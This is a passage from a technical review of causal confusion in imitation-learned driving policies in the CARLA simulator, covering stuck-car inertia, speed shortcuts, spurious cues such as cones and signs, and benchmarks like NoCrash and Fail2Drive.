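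Once the policy is driving, the rule keeps a stopped car stopped, because the policy applies no throttle at zero speed and the speed stays at zero without throttle. The car can restart only if the camera image changes and the policy gives the image enough weight. The image shows the real cause, the colour of the light, but Codevilla and colleagues shrank each image to 200 by 88 pixels, and a traffic light covers very few of them, while the policy receives the speed as a single clean number.

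Wen and colleagues treat inertia and the copycat problem as the same problem. This fits, since a policy that copies its last action will keep a stopped car stopped. However, Codevilla and colleagues' policy received no past frames, so it could infer its last action only from the car's current speed.

### NoCrash and the speed-prediction branch

Codevilla and colleagues' policy, CILRS, took as input one image from a front camera, the car's speed, and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction". The expert was a program with privileged information, including the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed to about 15 km/h for turns.

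To test the policy, the researchers built a benchmark called NoCrash. It has three traffic levels (empty, regular and dense), each with 25 routes. The tests use two small towns and six kinds of weather. The training data includes only one of the towns and four of the kinds of weather. An attempt succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision above a fixed severity. Running a red light does not end the attempt, so a policy that ignored every light could still succeed on an empty road, while one that stopped properly and never restarted would fail.

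To counter inertia, they trained part of the network to predict the car's current speed from the image. This part shared its image features with the part that outputs steering, throttle and brake. To predict speed, those features have to capture visual cues related to it, such as free space ahead, curves and the state of the traffic lights. The part that controls the car can then use these cues and depend less on the speed input. The shortcut is still available because the policy still receives the speed.

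The table gives the success rates, in percent, of policies trained on ten hours of driving, without and with the speed-prediction branch. Each rate is an average over three runs.

| Test conditions | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 92 → 97 | 72 → 83 | 28 → 42 |
| New weather | 98 → 96 | 69 → 77 | 27 → 47 |
| New town | 60 → 66 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 23 |
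| New town and weather | 66 → 90 | 54 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

The branch helped in nearly every setting, and most on empty roads in the new town and weather. In dense traffic, cars with the branch still failed to finish more than half of their runs. The results are overall success rates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from cars restarting and how much from better image features. Codevilla and colleagues still saw stuck cars after adding the branch and called it "not a final solution".

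### More recordings, more stuck cars

The researchers also trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most settings the policies trained on only ten hours did best, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

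An appendix gives a breakdown for ten and 100 hours. Its time-outs include stuck cars as well as cars that were merely slow.

| Test conditions and traffic | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Time-outs, 10 h | Time-outs, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, empty | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, empty | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and weather, empty | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
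| New town and weather, regular | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |
| New town and weather, dense | 24.7% | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% |

On empty roads in the new town and new weather, the policy's success rate fell by 35 points when it was trained on ten times as much data, and time-outs account for the whole drop. The decline was largely limited to runs where both the town and the weather were new. In familiar weather, the policy did slightly better on the new town's empty roads with more data.

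Codevilla and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of variety in the data. All the recordings came from one town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra 90 hours mostly repeated what the first ten had shown. Repetition explains diminishing returns more easily than it explains why more cars got stuck. If the ten hours were a fair sample of the hundred, both had about the same proportion of frames stopped at lights, so that proportion wouldn't explain the rise. The larger dataset may instead have led the network to fit the look of that town more closely, so that elsewhere it had little to rely on except the car's speed.

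Two other findings are reasons to doubt that more data generally makes driving worse. First, the policies in the table started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without that pretraining, policies succeeded most often with 100 hours of data, although inertia still became more common as the data grew. Second, results depend heavily on chance. Two policies that differed only in the random seed used for training failed in different ways in dense traffic, one mostly by hitting other vehicles and the other more often by stopping when nothing threatened it. Across 12 training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by as much as 38 points, even with ImageNet pretraining.

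### The Causal Imitative Model

A more direct approach is to work out which features of the scene cause the expert's speed and discard the rest. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues tried this in CARLA in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They used a statistical test that needs much less computation than de Haan and colleagues' method for finding causes, which becomes impractical with many features.

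They first drew an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles and trained a network to compress it into 128 numbers, each meant to describe a separate aspect of the scene. They then tested each number for Granger causality, a concept from economics. A variable X Granger-causes the speed if leaving out X's history makes forecasts of the speed worse:

error(speed, given everything known) < error(speed, given everything except the history of X)

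Only two of the 128 numbers passed. Varying one changed the positions of the cars directly in front and behind in the reconstructed picture, and varying the other changed the number of cars in front. A small network predicted the next speed from the last three values of these two numbers. A controller applied the throttle if the predicted speed was above the car's current speed and the brake otherwise. A separate, existing model, DIM, planned the path.

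Despite its name, Granger causality tests only whether one variable helps predict another. It identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that may influence the speed, and these data omitted an obvious one, the state of the traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues argue that this hardly mattered because their towns were busy and a car usually stood in front at the lights. Their system therefore learned to follow the car ahead, so the original example, a lone car at a light that turns green, remains largely untested.

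They measured inertia more strictly than Codevilla and colleagues, counting it only when the car had almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the time limit. They also counted collisions with other cars, because a policy can avoid getting stuck by driving on when it should stop. The table covers 100 tasks in each of two towns, the second of which was not in the training data.

| Method | Stuck, first town | Collided, first town | Stuck, second town | Collided, second town |
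|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed along DIM's path | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| The same, using all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| The same, with an ordinary compression network | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The full system got stuck far less often than DIM and had fewer collisions. But the version that skipped the causal selection and used all 128 numbers got stuck slightly less often than the full system, so the selection can't explain the drop in inertia. The selection may have reduced collisions, and it helped when the researchers adapted the system to a third town with only 100 examples. In that town, the version with selection got stuck in 20% of tasks and collided in 9%, compared with 22% and 16% for the version without it.

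A more likely explanation is that the network that chooses the target speed does not receive the car's own speed as an input. It receives the positions of other vehicles, and the controller later compares the target speed with the car's actual speed. Low speed therefore cannot directly cause the system to apply no throttle. Both low-inertia versions share this design, and the paper did not test its effect separately.

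### What else can hold a car at a green light

The version in the last row of that table didn't give the car's own speed to its speed predictor either, yet it stood still in 77% of tasks in the first town. Samsami and colleagues' inertia rate, like the eight-second measure before it, records that a car stopped and stayed stopped, but not whether low speed was the cue that kept it there. A policy that mistakes a green light for a red one, or a shadow for a pedestrian, would produce the same behavior.

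Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their policy received a camera image, the car's speed and its own previous steering, throttle and brake values, so it had ample opportunity to copy those values. They split the network into two stages, where the first learned to predict whether the expert was stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and the second used that prediction to choose the controls. The simulator had recorded the reason for each stop, which a recording of a human driver would not contain.

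Cultrera and colleagues used the eight-second measure on NoCrash. In the familiar town and weather, a single-stage version of the policy got stuck in 17% of runs on empty roads, 9% in regular traffic and 16% in dense traffic. The two-stage policy got stuck in 1%, 1% and 6%. It also ran fewer red lights (14% compared with 38% on empty roads), so it had not simply learned to start moving more readily.

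Their figures for new weather are harder to use because some contradict each other. They report inertia in 40% of the single-stage policy's runs on empty roads, but elsewhere give the same policy a 72% success rate and a 20% time-out rate. The time-out rate is consistent with the success rate, and it fell from 20% to 4% with the second stage. On busier roads, other vehicles moving can prompt a stuck car to restart, which may be why the empty roads were worst.

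The researchers then examined 50 runs in which the improved policy still got stuck at traffic lights. For each, they took the part of the image that the network weighted most and searched the training data for the patches that the network represented most similarly. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light. In another 18% they contained a pedestrian crossing, and in 3% a vehicle. Cultrera and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent inertia may be a failure of vision, to be fixed by improving the image network rather than the causal modeling.

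This is the best evidence against a single diagnosis, but it has limits. Images of red and green lights differ in only a few pixels, so a network might represent them similarly even when it drives off correctly. The paper shows a successful start in which all the matches were green, but gives no rate for successful starts in general. The two-stage design had also removed most of the stuck cars, leaving these 50 runs, so the 56% can't be applied to ordinary cloned policies.

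Codevilla and colleagues' traffic-light counts support the same conclusion. Their policy trained on 100 hours of driving crossed 27% of lights on red in the familiar town and weather, but 78% in a new town and new weather, where it also timed out in 42% of runs on empty roads. A policy that runs most red lights and also gets stuck that often is probably not responding to the lights at all.

Poor vision and the speed shortcut can also work together. As with the imperfect pedestrian detector at the crossing, a policy that gets little information from the image relies on whatever else predicts the expert's actions, and for a stationary car the prediction most likely to be right is that it will stay stopped. To separate the two causes in a particular case, an engineer could freeze the image of the green light and feed the policy a false speed of, say, 10 km/h. If the policy then applied the throttle,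 the original speed reading had been keeping it stopped. If it still braked, the problem would more likely be in how it processed the image.

Withholding the speed altogether is a poor solution, at least for this kind of policy. When Cultrera and colleagues replaced the speed and previous controls with random numbers, success in the familiar town fell from 98% to 82% on empty roads and from 90% to 50% in regular traffic.

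### Creep rules

Other researchers left the policy as it was and added a rule to get the car moving again. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a CARLA system that combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, the rule sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, enough to move it up to 6 metres, and then the policy takes over. The paper gives the inertia problem as the reason for the rule.

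The nudge can work whatever the cause. It raises the speed reading, which breaks the loop between low speed and no throttle, and it changes the camera's view, which may correct a misread light. An engineer therefore can't infer much about what was wrong from a successful nudge.

Creeping forward blindly would be dangerous in a traffic jam, so a safety check cancels the movement if the LiDAR detects anything in a small area in front of the car. The check doesn't cover traffic lights. The designers set the wait at 55 seconds because they expected every red light to be shorter than that, so a car with this fault may hold up traffic for almost a minute before the rule moves it forward.

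### Standing still in recent systems

Work from 2026 still reports cars that won't move. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe LOWP, a planner that scored 65.5 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. LOWP plans a path, and a conventional controller turns it into pedal and steering commands. A separate learned branch also outputs controls and can apply the brake when the controller has not commanded it. Que and colleagues found that this extra braking could leave the car at a standstill. They tried a rule that releases the brake, but the results did not settle whether it helped overall. Their finding places the fault in the brake output but does not establish which cue that output relied on.

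LOWP also has a recovery rule that reverses the car for one second, up to three times per route, if it has been under throttle for three seconds without moving. This could free a car pushing against an obstacle, but it can't help a policy with the inertia problem, because such a policy never presses the throttle.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measured how long eight driving systems stood still on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with privileged information and the best driving score of the eight, was stationary 20% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much waiting the routes require. Two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, were stationary 46% and 48% of the time and had the two lowest driving scores. SimLingo, a newer system built on a language model, was stationary 32% of the time but completed 71% of routes successfully.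 These results show that long standstills remain common, but the paper did not investigate why the cars stopped, so causal confusion may or may not be the cause.

Bench2Drive's scoring can also make this kind of failure look less serious. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a car that drives 60% of a route cleanly and then stops for good still earns 60 points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that an older CARLA protocol also cut the score by 30% each time a car drove too slowly. Most recent papers use a protocol that moves slow driving into a separate efficiency score and allows more time per route.

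The benchmark's comfort score even rewarded standing still. It divided each drive into one-second pieces and counted those without harsh movement, so the seconds a car spent stuck counted as comfortable. Across the eight systems, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the time spent stationary, and UniAD and VAD scored as the two most comfortable. When they scored comfort by distance travelled instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

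## Policies that react to crossings, signs and cones instead of hazards

Besides the car's own speed, a policy can learn to rely on things in the street that usually accompany a hazard, such as pedestrian crossing markings, a warning sign or a row of traffic cones. The usual example is a car that stops at every crossing.

### Where the crossing example comes from

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues mention this car in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), along with another that simply tries to cruise once it is given its own speed. They write that the literature on autonomous driving "cites many examples" of such confusion, but they give no reference for the crossing case and did not test it. Their experiments used a small grid world, a maze game and an Atari racing game. The agents learned from recorded actions and rewards (offline reinforcement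 learning) rather than only imitating an expert.

The grid world is only a row of coloured squares, but it is the environment closest to traffic. An agent queues behind other vehicles at a traffic light, and a tile in the image flashes yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped. Relying on the tile alone gives the right action in 98% of the data but fails when the agent is first in the queue at a red light. Agents that received the tile needed four times as many training steps to perform as well as agents that did not.

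The crossing example, like the brake lamp on the dashboard, is best treated as an illustration. It is plausible because the calculation with an imperfect pedestrian detector shows how cloning could produce this behavior. Measuring the effect would require comparing the car's response to the same crossing with and without a pedestrian, either in a simulator or by editing the pedestrian out of a real camera frame.

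*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a related test of a policy that learned by trial and error in simulation, with no expert to imitate. In 64 scenarios, a pedestrian waited beside the road at a crossing, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian walked across instead, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The crossing was there every time, so its markings alone can't explain when the car stopped. In another test, the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and found no evidence that it had been using them. Neither result is strong evidence of how a policy trained by cloning would behave.

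### Braking for a parked car before it moves

The measured case closest to the crossing example involves parked cars. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a planner that drives in the CARLA simulator using a list of nearby objects, each with an exact position, size and speed, instead of camera images. The researchers can delete a cone or move a car by changing an entry in the list, and any change in the plan must come from that edit.

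PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert. It handled CARLA's standard tasks well, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive to the expert's 97.0, so generally poor driving does not explain its failures.

In one of these standard tasks, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, which has to brake. The planner outputs the ego vehicle's positions over the next two seconds, so in training it had to predict some of the expert's braking before the parked car had moved. It could do so because CARLA arranges the parked cars in this scenario in a way that occurs nowhere else. Like the painted crossing, this arrangement accompanies the hazard and is visible earlier.

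Gerstenecker and colleagues took one moment from this scenario and placed the ego vehicle at different distances from the parked car. The planner slowed down as the distance shrank, as it should if the parked car were about to pull out. But at less than 6 metres it planned to drive on at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

The sudden change happens because CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to time when the parked car pulls out. If the planner brakes too early, the parked car pulls out later, when the ego vehicle is closer to it than the expert ever was. The recordings contain no example of a car pulling out that late. A single wrong cue can therefore make the planner brake before it needs to and then accelerate when the parked car pulls out.

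The researchers showed this in detail in only one scene, although they report similar anticipation in other scenarios with parked vehicles. They consider this a general problem for planners that predict a future path, and say that CARLA worsens it by making the scene so easy to recognise.

### Cones as a signal to change lane

A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign with cones behind it, and the expert changes lane to get past. Researchers tested the planner PlanT 2.0 by editing one such site in three ways. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around it, as if it were in the car's own lane. The planner also adjusted its path when they moved the site to the right of the lane. When they left the site in place but removed the cones, PlanT 2.0 did not react to the remaining warning sign.

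PlanT 2.0 had learned to react to the cones, wherever they stood. Construction sites were the only source of static objects in its input, and they always had cones, so the rule "change lane when there are cones" worked throughout the training recordings. In the crossing calculation, the policy relies on a wrong cue because its detector is unreliable, whereas PlanT 2.0 had exact information about every object and still learned a wrong cue, because the cones and the obstruction always appeared together.

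The planner's lane change was also a fixed response. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the planned path was no steeper and ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the recordings contain few alternatives.

The planner also used the car's own heading as a cue that the way was clear. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the recordings a car at an angle to its lane has a clear road ahead. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle in four scenarios with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the oncoming vehicles. The training data already included slightly shifted and rotated positions, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

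PlanT 2.0 does not receive the car's own speed as an input. In early experiments, adding it did more harm than good, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion. But the planner does receive the speed limit, and seems to have used it as a substitute for speed. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more room to stop. A car moving slowly on a road with a high speed limit could then brake too late, or even accelerate to match the braking pattern the planner had learned.

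All of these are open-loop tests on a few scenes. They show convincingly what the planner responded to in those scenes, but not how often it would crash as a result.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one element

The same three researchers then tested driving in closed loop with *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). They built 200 short routes, averaging 219 metres, in CARLA's Town 13, a map of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The routes form 100 pairs, and the two routes in each pair share the same location, road layout and traffic. The familiar route uses standard CARLA material, while the altered route contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios lack.

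The 17 kinds of change fall into four categories. The robustness category adds things that should make no difference, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a crowd on the pavement. Two visual categories alter the appearance or layout of a hazard. In one, the car has to steer around the hazard, and in the other it has to slow down or stop. The behavioural category requires actions that the training data rarely or never shows, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

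The benchmark takes the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) from Bench2Drive and combines them in a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

On the altered routes, for example, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean (HM) of 62.2. The HM is closer to the lower number than to the higher one. If no run succeeds, the HM is zero, however far the car got.

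The researchers tested seven learned models with three random seeds each. They also extended PDM-Lite with rules for the new scenarios to check that the altered routes were solvable.

| Model | Main input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | HM, familiar | HM, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
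| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Extended PDM-Lite (rules) | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

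The success rate of the learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms and 15 percentage points in absolute terms. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, gives the formula for the relative change as 100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative fall even though it was the only one of the seven models given exact object positions, so better perception evidently would not have been enough to prevent the fall. SimLingo had the next largest, so starting from a model trained on large amounts of text and images did not prevent a large fall either.

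Newer systems score higher. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports HM scores of 78.3 and 91.4 on the altered routes for systems based on a planner called BridgeDrive. However, results for the individual changes are more informative than an overall score about which cues a policy uses.

The researchers concentrate on the four models with an HM above 70 on the familiar routes, because percentage changes are hard to interpret for the weaker models. UniAD, for example, appeared to improve by 84% when it had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but its HM there was only 13.0. For the four stronger models, how far HM fell depended heavily on the kind of change.

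| Category | Example of a change | Correct response | Average change in HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Roadworks in the opposite lane | Drive on | −4.4% |
| Visual, slowing or stopping | An animal crosses instead of a person | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| Visual, steering | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | Steer around it | −33.6% |
| Behavioural | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

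### Removing the sign or the cones

Construction sites provide the clearest evidence of wrong cues, because the researchers could remove one part of the site and leave the rest in the road. PlanT 2.0 succeeded every time at the standard sites, with an HM of 100. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, it failed every time and its HM fell to 0, even though it received the sign's exact position. This closed-loop result confirms what the earlier edits had suggested.

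TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its HM fell from 33.15 to 0 when the researchers removed the sign. Signs and cones had always appeared together in the training recordings, so a policy could have learned a rule based on either one and still done well in training.

The evidence about TransFuser++ is weaker, however, because it already did badly at the complete sites, with an HM of 33.15. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that it had learned the LiDAR pattern of a standard site, since SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to erase the sign from the camera image alone, and then from the LiDAR data alone.

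The number of routes is also small. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained version of SimLingo on the same benchmark. Its success rates are all multiples of 20% for 14 of the 17 kinds of change, and multiples of 10% for the other three. This fits five pairs for each of the 14 and ten for each of the three, which adds up to 100 pairs. Altered construction sites are among the 14, so five pairs probably covered missing signs, missing cones and substituted objects. A fall from 100 to 0 may therefore rest on only one or two routes.

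HM scores also dropped when the researchers blocked the lane with unfamiliar objects, to 11.44 for HiP-AD, 11.73 for PlanT 2.0, 11.90 for SimLingo and 22.78 for TransFuser++. In one scene, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the system marked no object there. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so the researchers doubt that an unfamiliar visual style explains the failures. They conclude that the models steer around familiar obstacle types rather than working out which parts of the road are free.

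SimLingo may also have learned to pass construction zones on the left. Zhong and colleagues describe a construction site where the road was free on the right, but SimLingo tended to steer left, towards oncoming traffic. They say this is consistent with training data in which construction zones were mostly on the right side of the road. They describe only one scenario and did not test a mirrored version of the site.

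Policies coped much better when the right response was to slow down or stop. The researchers covered parts of stop signs with stickers, snow and other textures, and three of the four models were unaffected. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose visible legs look somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes marked an animal's legs as a pedestrian. A policy that responds to human-like legs has learned a more useful cue than one that brakes only for CARLA's pedestrian figures, but it still relies on shape.

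Priority at junctions gave a clearer example of a wrong cue. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did so instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. PlanT 2.0 receives emergency vehicles as a separate type of object, so it could easily rely on the type instead of the other vehicle's movement.

### Driving on when the road is blocked

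Scores fell most in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's HM fell by 69.5% in this scenario, and TransFuser++'s fell by 26.7%. In one of these scenes, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, so the error was in how it used the detection.

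In another scenario, a wall stands across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The HM of all four models fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to fit the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although its LiDAR should have registered a solid surface.

In a third scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, and the car should follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. SimLingo's HM fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of cases (13 of 15 runs, if there were five routes and three seeds). SimLingo can describe its driving in words, and its descriptions often referred to a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It planned to slow down, but models in this scenario often came too close to the pedestrians and hit them when they paused.

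A design choice may have made these pauses especially dangerous for PlanT 2.0. The planner's input includes pedestrians only while they are moving. The researchers added this rule to prevent a deadlock in which the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, but the simulator doesn't make the pedestrian walk until the car comes closer. If the rule was still in use, a pedestrian who paused in the lane would have disappeared from the planner's input.

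Gerstenecker and colleagues see a common pattern in these failures. In unfamiliar situations, the models fall back on memorised driving, usually following the lane, when they should stop or wait. Cloning makes this likely because most recorded driving is lane following and the expert could get past every obstacle it met. In the earlier PlanT 2.0 study, cars often kept accelerating after a collision because the recordings contained only successful drives.

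The pattern does not establish causal confusion in every case. A policy that has never had to wait at a wall may fail only because its training included no relevant example. Zhong and colleagues similarly attribute a run in which SimLingo accelerated towards a fire truck blocking the road to a lack of training on dangerous situations. When they retrained the model on situations it had got itself into, with an expert showing what to do, its HM in the behavioural scenarios rose from 31.2 to 62.0.

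The comparison also exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity in this category. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route contains no hazard, so a score near 100 shows only that the car can follow an open road. The drop in score on the altered route therefore reflects both the difficulty of handling any hazard and the added difficulty of handling an unfamiliar one. The construction-site edits are better evidence about cues because both routes in each pair require the car to get past an obstacle.

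### Needless reactions were less common

Fail2Drive found that unnecessary reactions, such as stopping at an empty crossing, were much rarer than failures to react. Besides the crowds and misplaced roadworks, its robustness routes included advertisements and bus stops with pictures of a child or a red light. On these routes, TransFuser++ had an HM of 93.7, SimLingo 86.8, PlanT 2.0 82.9 and HiP-AD 82.3. Fail2Drive concludes that avoiding an overreaction is substantially easier than producing a new behaviour.

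PlanT 2.0 was again the most sensitive to misplaced objects. It swerved for a construction site to the right of the road as if the site were in its lane. It also made a wide detour around a mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA's construction sites often have cones. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lane beside construction sites to the right of the road, but usually drove on. Both models drove about 10% slower on the altered robustness routes.

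Researchers have observed PlanT 2.0 making both errors expected of a policy that learned the wrong cue. It swerved when cones, or something placed like them, stood outside its path, and it drove on when the obstacle in its lane had no cones. For TransFuser++, only the failure to react is well documented.

The good scores on the robustness routes are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. Driving on is the correct response in these tests, so a policy that follows its lane whenever it encounters something unfamiliar will pass them, but the same behavior makes it fail at a blocked road.

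The driving score and success rate also don't capture many needless reactions, because they penalise collisions, traffic violations and running out of time, but not a brief stop for no reason. A car that stopped for three seconds at every empty crossing could still score 100. The 10% drop in speed is a sign of hesitation that barely affects the main scores, but on a real road hesitation can annoy passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

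Making a policy more cautious may also shift the balance between the two errors. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, SimLingo's HM on the robustness routes fell from 86.8 to 80.7 after retraining, while its behavioural score nearly doubled. They suggest the retrained model was too careful around oddly placed construction sites and ran out of time. It also used a different underlying language model from the published SimLingo, which may explain part of the difference.

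### How much comes from the simulator

In the current version of CARLA, pedestrians appear only when a scenario needs them, so a pedestrian's presence strongly predicts that the car will have to react. A policy trained on real streets would see many people standing on the pavement who don't affect its driving. The researchers added crowds on the pavement to test whether policies had learned to react to pedestrians merely because they were present. The crowds may not have tested this for PlanT 2.0, since they would not appear in its input if it still received only moving pedestrians.

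Construction sites are also more uniform in CARLA than on real roads, and the expert that drives past them follows fixed rules. Some of the shortcuts that Fail2Drive exposed might never form with a larger and more varied set of recordings, which would include cones where no lane is blocked and lanes blocked by things other than cones. In their PlanT 2.0 study, Gerstenecker and colleagues similarly recommend more varied obstacles and expert behaviour, and acknowledge that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA.

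The map also affects the results. Almost 40% of the training data for the main version of PlanT 2.0 came from drives in Town 13. When the researchers left that town out of training, the model's normalised driving score on long routes there fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Fail2Drive uses the same town, so PlanT 2.0's high scores on the familiar routes may partly reflect training in that town.

Fail2Drive limits its conclusions to controlled tests in simulation and does not claim that its results transfer directly to real cars. It defends simulation as a way to stage dangerous events that would be too costly or risky on a road. It also argues that the difference between the two routes in a pair still measures the effect of the change, because both routes share the simulator's unrealistic graphics. It treats robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world.

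Pairing does account for the graphics, as long as the new object is no more unfamiliar to the policy than the old one. The claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary is harder to defend as a general rule, because a policy trained on varied real streets might fail in CARLA due to the unfamiliar images and still drive well outside it. The claim is more convincing for the seven models in the study, which learned to drive in CARLA. If a policy can't handle a missing cone in the simulator where it was trained, there is little reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar roadworks on a real street.

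## Cues from other traffic, from the route and from what only the expert could see

Cones and warning signs stand still, and an expert driver seldom needs to respond to them unless they are in the way. Other road users are more ambiguous cues. At many junctions, the lights for opposite directions turn green together, so oncoming cars start moving at about the same time as the expert. Their movement is good evidence that the light has changed, but it didn't cause the expert to go.

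### Setting off with the opposing traffic

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, report that a policy in CARLA sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when opposing traffic moved, while the light was still red. The policy, Learning by Cheating, is trained in two stages. A teacher first learns to drive with a near-perfect overhead view of the scene, and a student then learns to imitate the teacher from camera images.

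The same student sometimes ran red lights or failed to restart after stopping at one. These problems seemed to occur mainly when no other vehicles were nearby, which would fit a policy that relied on other vehicles as its cue to go. But Biswas and colleagues did not count the cases or rerun a scene with the opposing cars held still, so this is only an informal observation. The student's camera images came from a single moment, so they didn't show movement directly. If the student used the opposing cars, it probably responded to their position, such as a car already in the middle of the junction.

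To find out which parts of the image affected the policy's output, the researchers blurred one region at a time and measured the change. In a scene with the car stopped at a red light, the largest changes came from blurring regions such as the base of the traffic light, which does not show the light's colour. This is only one scene, and the base could be a reasonable cue for where to stop.

Their remedy used the eye movements of human drivers. Seven people drove in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, which produced about 70 minutes of usable recordings. For each set of images, the researchers made one copy with the regions the driver had looked at blurred and another with everything else blurred. They then fine-tuned the policy with an additional loss:

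L = max(‖φ(x) − φ(x₊)‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(x₋)‖² + α, 0)

Here x is the original set of images, x₊ is the copy blurred where the driver did not look, x₋ is the copy blurred where the driver did look, and φ is the network's internal representation. The loss is zero when blurring the regions the driver looked at changes the representation by at least α more than blurring the rest does.

Biswas and colleagues compare several ways of fine-tuning in a longer version of the paper. The driving score is out of 100, and the overlap measures how closely the regions that affected the policy matched those that human drivers looked at.

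| Fine-tuning | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human driving, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human driving, cloning and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and rule-based driving, cloning loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and rule-based driving, cloning and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Rule-based driving with synthetic gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

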